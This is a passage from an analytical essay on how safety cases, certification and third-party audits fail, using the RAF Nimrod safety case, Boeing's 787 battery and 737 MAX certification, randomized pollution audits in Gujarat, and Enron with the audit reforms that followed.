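None of these errors was hard to find. Anyone who looked into the compartment could have seen that it had no extinguisher, and a crew member could have explained when the duct was in use. The leak rate was far too low. If the figure covered a whole aircraft, about 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

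BAE Systems had listed the danger of fire from the duct as Hazard H73. However, it left 40% of the hazards "Open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

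The Ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without proper supervision, and it signed the work off. QinetiQ also signed it off, without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a duct in the same cooling system burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

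Three organisations had signed off the aircraft, but the second and third had largely trusted the first, so their approval added little to the chance of catching the fault.

The three failures also had a common cause. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case only had to record what everyone knew. Those 30 years were real evidence, but for most of them the aircraft was younger, flew less intensively or lacked the permanent refuelling equipment. The record also included many fuel leaks, which people had come to regard as normal.

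The people involved were also under pressure. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes repeated reorganisations and a target of cutting the military support organisation's costs by 20% over about five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that both had distracted the Ministry from safety.

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and the evidence supports him well, even allowing for hindsight. Hazard H73 was already on the list. BAE Systems had missed the route from the relief valve, but earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage. The method may have had quite high detection power if used properly, but what these organisations did had close to zero, and the signed document gave the RAF false assurance.

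### What changed afterwards

The Ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, a decision he welcomed in a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). On 1 April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. The authority is part of the Ministry but separate from the people who prepare safety cases, so nobody approves their own safety case. Named "duty holders" are now personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

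Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand, and he proposed calling them "Risk Cases" because the name "safety case" encouraged people to assume the aircraft was safe. The new name has not replaced the old one, even in the authority's manual.

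Haddon-Cave also listed twelve common failings of military safety cases in general. One was auditors' habit of examining the process that produced a safety case and not its substance, which is a form of decoupling. He pointed out that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint years earlier to Lord Cullen, who was investigating the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

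The reforms did not quickly fix this. By the time outside researchers reported to it in 2016, the Military Aviation Authority had found that people in military aviation still understood safety cases poorly, and that too often a safety case was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it. These findings are somewhat encouraging about the authority, because its auditors had noticed a problem that an inspection of procedures would have missed.

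### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* examines how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Her best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Engineers asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may stop when they have enough. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, reporting research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

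Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply to Leveson on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues from personal experience. It reports that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment under both safety-case rules and civil aviation rules, and that the writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors of safety cases work. This is one person's experience, and even if it were typical, it would not show that safety cases are free of bias, because both systems could be equally biased.

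The Nimrod case partly supports Leveson. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a nearly pure case of confirmation bias. But no method would have worked if the contractor concealed unfinished work and the adviser signed off reports it had not read. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, both advocates of safety cases, propose a remedy close to what Leveson's objection implies. They want a safety case to argue that specific risks are under control, and to show where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. Kelly adds that a regulator needs people skilled at attacking such arguments, and that organisations often overlook this skill.

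There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Zotov observes that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea stopped after safety cases were introduced. Safety cases may be part of the reason, but companies changed much else after Piper Alpha, and major accidents are rare. If they happened at random about once a decade, about one 20-year period in seven would have none. Habli and colleagues fairly note that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective either, but that does not strengthen the evidence for safety cases.

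Some researchers have tried to make safety cases more rigorous by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the techniques, they found a case in which the result was implausible. They could not test the other three this way because they had no suitable example to alter.

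One technique scored an argument covering 21 hazards at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the others masked the change. When they then counted 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.08. With another technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A third technique could give very high confidence in a list of hazards written and checked by two hopelessly incompetent engineers, provided that they worked independently and someone had kept records of their training.

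A technique that goes wrong in contrived cases may still be useful in ordinary ones, but its inventors would have to show that. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, whose answers the researchers used both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, which is evidence only of their opinion. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores go on to have fewer accidents. The second check would be far more informative, but it is hard to do because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

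## Boeing's certification of the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a government regulator agrees that its design meets the safety rules. In the United States that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the Boeing 787 in 2011 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Both approvals followed years of testing and review under long-established rules, but each time the reviewers missed a false assumption by Boeing's engineers. The false assumption about the 787 led to two battery failures, which killed nobody, and the one about the 737 MAX led to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

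### How an airliner gets its certificate

The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and class each failure by its worst effect. The class then sets how rare the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
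| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not accept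 the number alone as proof and also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

Engineers usually calculate these rates from the failure rates of the parts. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and neither failure makes the other more likely, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is invalid if a single fire or maintenance error could disable both pumps, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes.

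Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is present in every copy from the start, so a second computer running the same program offers no protection against it. Complex software also has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how carefully the developers worked, usually under the industry standard DO-178C. The standard assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A has 71 objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, only two of which need a separate checker. The checker may be a colleague in the same company, who is likely to share some of the developer's blind spots.

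American law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which FAA-approved Boeing employees act on the regulator's behalf. These employees can rule that a test or report shows compliance, though only the FAA can approve the whole design. They know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, which should help them find faults. But Boeing pays them, and they work among the people whose assumptions they are supposed to question.

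### Why testing cannot establish such low rates

If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, a tester must run the system without failure for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of lasting. This requires rt to be about 3, so the test must last about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

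Testing many copies of a system at once does not provide enough evidence to confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. At that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a single failure over 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours. Even if the fleet had no failures in that time, its record would only support a claim that the rate was below about one per 33 million hours.

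Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also considers extrapolating a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

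Confidence in such a system therefore has to come mostly from something other than its test record. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will do so for another 1,000. A good record for the development method adds only limited confidence. Even if ten out of ten earlier products met the target, the same kind of observer should see a one-in-12 chance that the next will not, and in practice nobody can be sure that all ten did. Mathematical proof can rule out some design errors, but it applies to a description of the system, and the description may be wrong.

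By the time Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation. That left doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testing program could recognise a wrong answer. They also complained that the industry still collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. They paraphrased the predecessor of DO-178C as demanding a very low probability of failure and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification", because nobody could prove that the probability was so low. Some readers called this a caricature. Others concluded instead, from the same mathematics, that regulators are right not to demand a demonstration nobody can give. That is reasonable, but it means that "one in a billion" is a design target backed by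 judgement rather than a measurement.

### The 787's batteries

The 787 was to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. An internal short circuit can heat a battery cell until the cell's own chemical reactions keep heating it, a process called thermal runaway. The FAA knew this, and in 2007 it added nine special conditions to its rules, one of which required a design that would prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

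On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another 787's battery failed in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide. In both cases, one of the battery's eight cells had overheated and made others overheat.

Boeing's safety assessment had made this seem impossible. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, Boeing classed smoke with fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire, so it applied the one-in-a-billion target to that. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would produce smoke from that cell alone, and that the aircraft's ventilation could remove the smoke.

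The evidence for this came largely from one test. In November 2006 the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and its neighbours became warmer, but none of them vented. Boeing and its suppliers told the NTSB there had been other nail tests of whole batteries, but they had no records of them.

GS Yuasa had used an early version of the battery at the temperature of a typical flight, and it had not connected the battery's case to an electrical ground, as the aircraft does. After the 2013 failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the experiment under other conditions:

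| Battery temperature | Case not grounded | Case grounded, as on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| About 10–15°C (GS Yuasa, 2006) | Did not spread | Not tested |
| 30°C (Japanese investigators) | Did not spread | Spread |
| 70°C, the battery's maximum | Spread (American investigators) | Spread (Japanese investigators) |

Either heat or grounding seems to have been enough to make the runaway spread, although there were few tests. The original experiment had neither. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) told the FAA what it had found about the ground wire, and concluded that the 2006 result did not justify leaving internal short circuits out of the safety assessment.

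Even under the right conditions, one test could have missed the danger. If runaway spread in only one short circuit out of five, a single nail test would fail to show it 80% of the time, and Boeing would need 14 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In the same month as the nail test, a development battery also caught fire at the company designing its charger. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other had then been overcharged. The suppliers responded by adding protection against abnormal charging. In 2009 another cell vented during a test of the electrical system, but the failure did not spread. A Boeing representative later cited that event as evidence that failures stayed within one cell. The NTSB rejected this because the test had not been designed to show whether a failure would spread.

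Boeing also estimated that a cell would vent only once in about 10 million flight hours. (Rae and Alexander give the figure as one in ten billion, but both accident investigation reports give it as one in 10 million.) Boeing based this estimate on GS Yuasa's experience with about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. That may well have been enough data, since 14,000 cells running continuously for two years would support a claim of about this size for an eight-cell battery. The weakness was in applying the data to an aircraft, because the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used, and industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude.

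The two failures came within the 787's first 52,000 flight hours. If Boeing's rate had been correct for the aircraft as a whole, the chance of two or more failures in that many hours would have been about one in 74,000.

Boeing's authorised employees and the FAA's own engineers both reviewed the safety assessment, and neither found the problem. The assessment neither stated nor defended the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell. No document linked each special condition to the test meant to satisfy it, and the surviving minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of the subject. These omissions made the gap harder to see, but they only partly excuse the reviewers. The FAA had written a rule against thermal runaway, and a reviewer who asked which test showed compliance with it would have found the single nail test. Rae and Alexander class the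 test, the assessment and both reviews as probatively blind.

The checks on manufacturing were no better. GS Yuasa scanned the inside of every finished cell and rejected fewer than 1%. Rae and Alexander report that the scans could not show wrinkles or stray debris, although the NTSB notes that it never received the scanner's settings. Thales, the contractor between Boeing and GS Yuasa, audited the factory twice and found 11 discrepancies, none directly related to making the battery or its cells. The FAA had not audited the factory, because it regarded the battery as a backup and its method of choosing suppliers to inspect had not selected GS Yuasa. Boeing and the FAA sent auditors after the fire, but many of their findings concerned written procedures, part markings and assembly instructions, which may have mattered but had little to do with whether one burning cell would ignite the next.

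IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Raps Some Knuckles With Boeing Battery-Fire Report* quotes a Boeing vice president admitting at the hearings that, in retrospect, the approach had not been conservative enough. In a more conservative redesign, Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a container with its own vent, so that the aircraft could survive even if the calculations were wrong again. In January 2014, a cell in one of the new batteries overheated on a parked 787 in Tokyo, and early reports indicated that the container had held what leaked out.

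### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when it detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high acceleration. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, removed the acceleration condition, and raised the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the wing's angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

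Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" and did not raise the class after the expansion. That class depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor.

Boeing had some evidence against the estimate. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. The NTSB's 2019 report on the assumptions behind the design said that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that might cause it. In a real failure,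 pilots would also face several misleading alarms at once.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not given the agency certification documents detailing the change. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

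On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators listed Boeing's assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the missing guidance among the causes, along with maintenance and crew mistakes.

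The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. American investigators later argued that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew's actions, and that a bird had probably broken the sensor. Neither point does much to excuse the design, since birds often hit aircraft.

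The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's concealment and weak oversight by the FAA. Faulty assumptions and concealment call for different remedies, because a better reviewer might have questioned the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but could not have assessed a test result that Boeing withheld. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify, with simulator or flight tests where necessary, that pilots will notice a failure and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. It still considers the probability of a crew's mistake infeasible to calculate.

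### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids companies from interfering with them. An expert panel set up under that law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA had made retaliation against these employees less likely but still possible.

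On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel at the factory so that nearby rivets could be repaired, and whoever closed it did not replace the four bolts that held it in place. The workers had not recorded opening the panel, and because that record would have triggered an inspection, no one inspected it.

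In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and found that the FAA's surveillance had failed to deal with repeated lapses of the same kind. The New York Times had reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks when the FAA examined 737 MAX production after the accident. Such a high failure rate suggests that inspectors could have found many of these problems before the accident.

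The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which declare each finished aircraft safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years from June 2025. On 29 September 2025 it began to return part of the authority to issue certificates, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA said that this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. That may be a better use of their time, because an inspector who saw only the finished aircraft could not easily have noticed bolts missing behind a cabin wall.

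### Why flying is nevertheless so safe

The same certification system has coincided with a very good safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, compared with one for every 350,000 in the decade from 1968. Critics who point to flaws in the certification process also have to explain this record.

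In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer accepts that neither tests nor calculations can establish the reliability of a new airliner, and argues that the industry learned to build reliable ones mainly through experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators study the failures in detail. Most of a new model is therefore already familiar. Downer concludes that aviation's record is a poor reason to trust similar calculations about technologies without that history, such as nuclear reactors.

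Littlewood and Strigini made the related point in 1993 that engineers can build up trust through a series of small changes to a proven design. The 787's battery fits this well, since Boeing departed from experience and the new part soon failed. The 737 MAX is more awkward for Downer, because it was a derivative of one of the world's most familiar aircraft and MCAS was a small addition to it. Pointing out that MCAS itself was new doesn't settle the matter, because almost any fatal change will look new afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini also found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and without one, engineers cannot know in advance how much of the old design's record still applies.

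Experience and certification are also hard to separate, because modern airliners have had both. The FAA credits the combination of its guidance and fail-safe design, which keeps an aircraft flyable after something breaks. This part of certification does not depend on knowing tiny probabilities. For example, Boeing's correction to MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, made the software compare both sensors and stop acting if they disagreed. An engineer can see why that is safer without knowing how often a sensor will fail.

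## Who chooses and pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat and company accounts

Boeing pays the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Most outside auditors also depend on the organization they audit, which chooses them, pays them and can replace them. This gives them a reason to overlook serious faults, since reporting one may lose them the client and a thorough examination costs more. The bias need not be deliberate. Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

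Reputation, legal liability and inspection, however, give auditors reasons to be strict. Investors are more likely to believe accounts signed by a strict auditor, so a sound company may be willing to pay more for one, though a company with something to hide will prefer a lenient one. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and a regulator can re-examine its work and withdraw its licence. These pressures work only if somebody notices that an audit was bad, which, as Power argued, seldom happens unless the audited organisation collapses.

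### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. In response, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to measure the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

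These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never used them. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives" (quoted in a teaching case by Pande, 2016).

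By then Duflo and colleagues had begun an experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
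- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

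### What the re-measurements found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. The re-measurements put the true figure at 41%. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the re-measurements fell in that range. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only 7 of every 59, a detection power of about 12%.

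They did somewhat better across all eight pollutants that the researchers compared:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' detection power, at most | 35% | 86% |
| Share of clean readings that were wrong, at least | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if auditors never falsely reported a violation. False reports of compliance fell from about 29% of all readings to about 5%, a drop of roughly 80%.

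Advance notice might explain some of the gap under the old system, because auditors announced their visits and the colleges did not, so a plant could have run its filters properly only on the day of the audit. It cannot explain the improvement, because plants under the new system also knew when the auditor was coming. Better auditors do not explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and across the experiment the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system. These firms were already able to find violations but had little reason to do so under the old system.

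Some misreporting continued under the new system. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made the average difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

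The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, these penalties made up under 10% of its actions. The audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

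### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which part worked. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not work on their own. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants continued to choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business.

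Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Auditors' pollution readings at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, although something else could have changed at the same time. This uncertainty matters to any government that wants to adopt only the cheaper parts of the package. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

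Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015, but only partly. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie found in 2019 that the regulator still had not introduced on-site rechecks and its officials were only reading the reports. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff and money, or pressure from existing auditors, may explain this. Without the rechecks, the regulator has no reliable way to notice if a plant pays its assigned auditor on the side.

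Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the "project proponent", meaning the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

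### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-known failure of a company-paid auditor is Arthur Andersen's audit of the American energy company Enron. Andersen was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron was hiding debts and inflating its profits through partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account.

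Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm's clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's reputation had been worth billions, but the risk of losing it did not make the firm resist one large client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which combined several safeguards. A company's chief executive and finance chief must certify its accounts, and management must assess its internal controls every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it created the PCAOB to inspect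 them. (The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 resembles this package.)

The company still pays for its own audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The PCAOB's inspectors, by contrast, are paid from a pool, to which companies and brokers are contributing $306 million in 2026 through a compulsory fee (SEC, 2026). The SEC oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget.

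### What a deficient audit is

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share in which they found a serious deficiency:

| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
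| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

An audit counts as deficient here if the inspectors believe the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The PCAOB (2026) found three deficient audits out of 64 in its inspection of Deloitte, but states that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong. The auditor may have reached a true conclusion with too little evidence. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, reports that only one company had to correct its published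 accounts across 312 audits reviewed in 2025.

This is only limited reassurance, because companies correct their accounts only when somebody finds the error, and inspectors mainly read the auditor's files rather than audit the company again. A deficient audit also gives false assurance even when the accounts are right. However, the rates probably overstate how common deficient audits are, since inspectors choose most audits for their riskiness and only some at random, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes.

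The engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured the pollution itself, so they could calculate how many violations the auditors had missed. The PCAOB's deficiency rate shows how often auditors did too little work, but not how many false accounts they missed.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Several studies suggest that inspection helps. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors it could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might go out of business, though more frequent warnings are not necessarily more accurate.

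Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) came closer to measuring detection. They found that when inspectors criticised an audit firm's audits of internal controls more heavily, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on controls, including at companies whose accounts were misstated. It also charged higher fees, which suggests it was doing more work.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors found the accounts more credible. The stronger reaction does not by itself show that their confidence was justified. None of these studies assigned inspections at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Together, though, they make it likely that inspection improved at least some audits.

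### The disputed results of 2025

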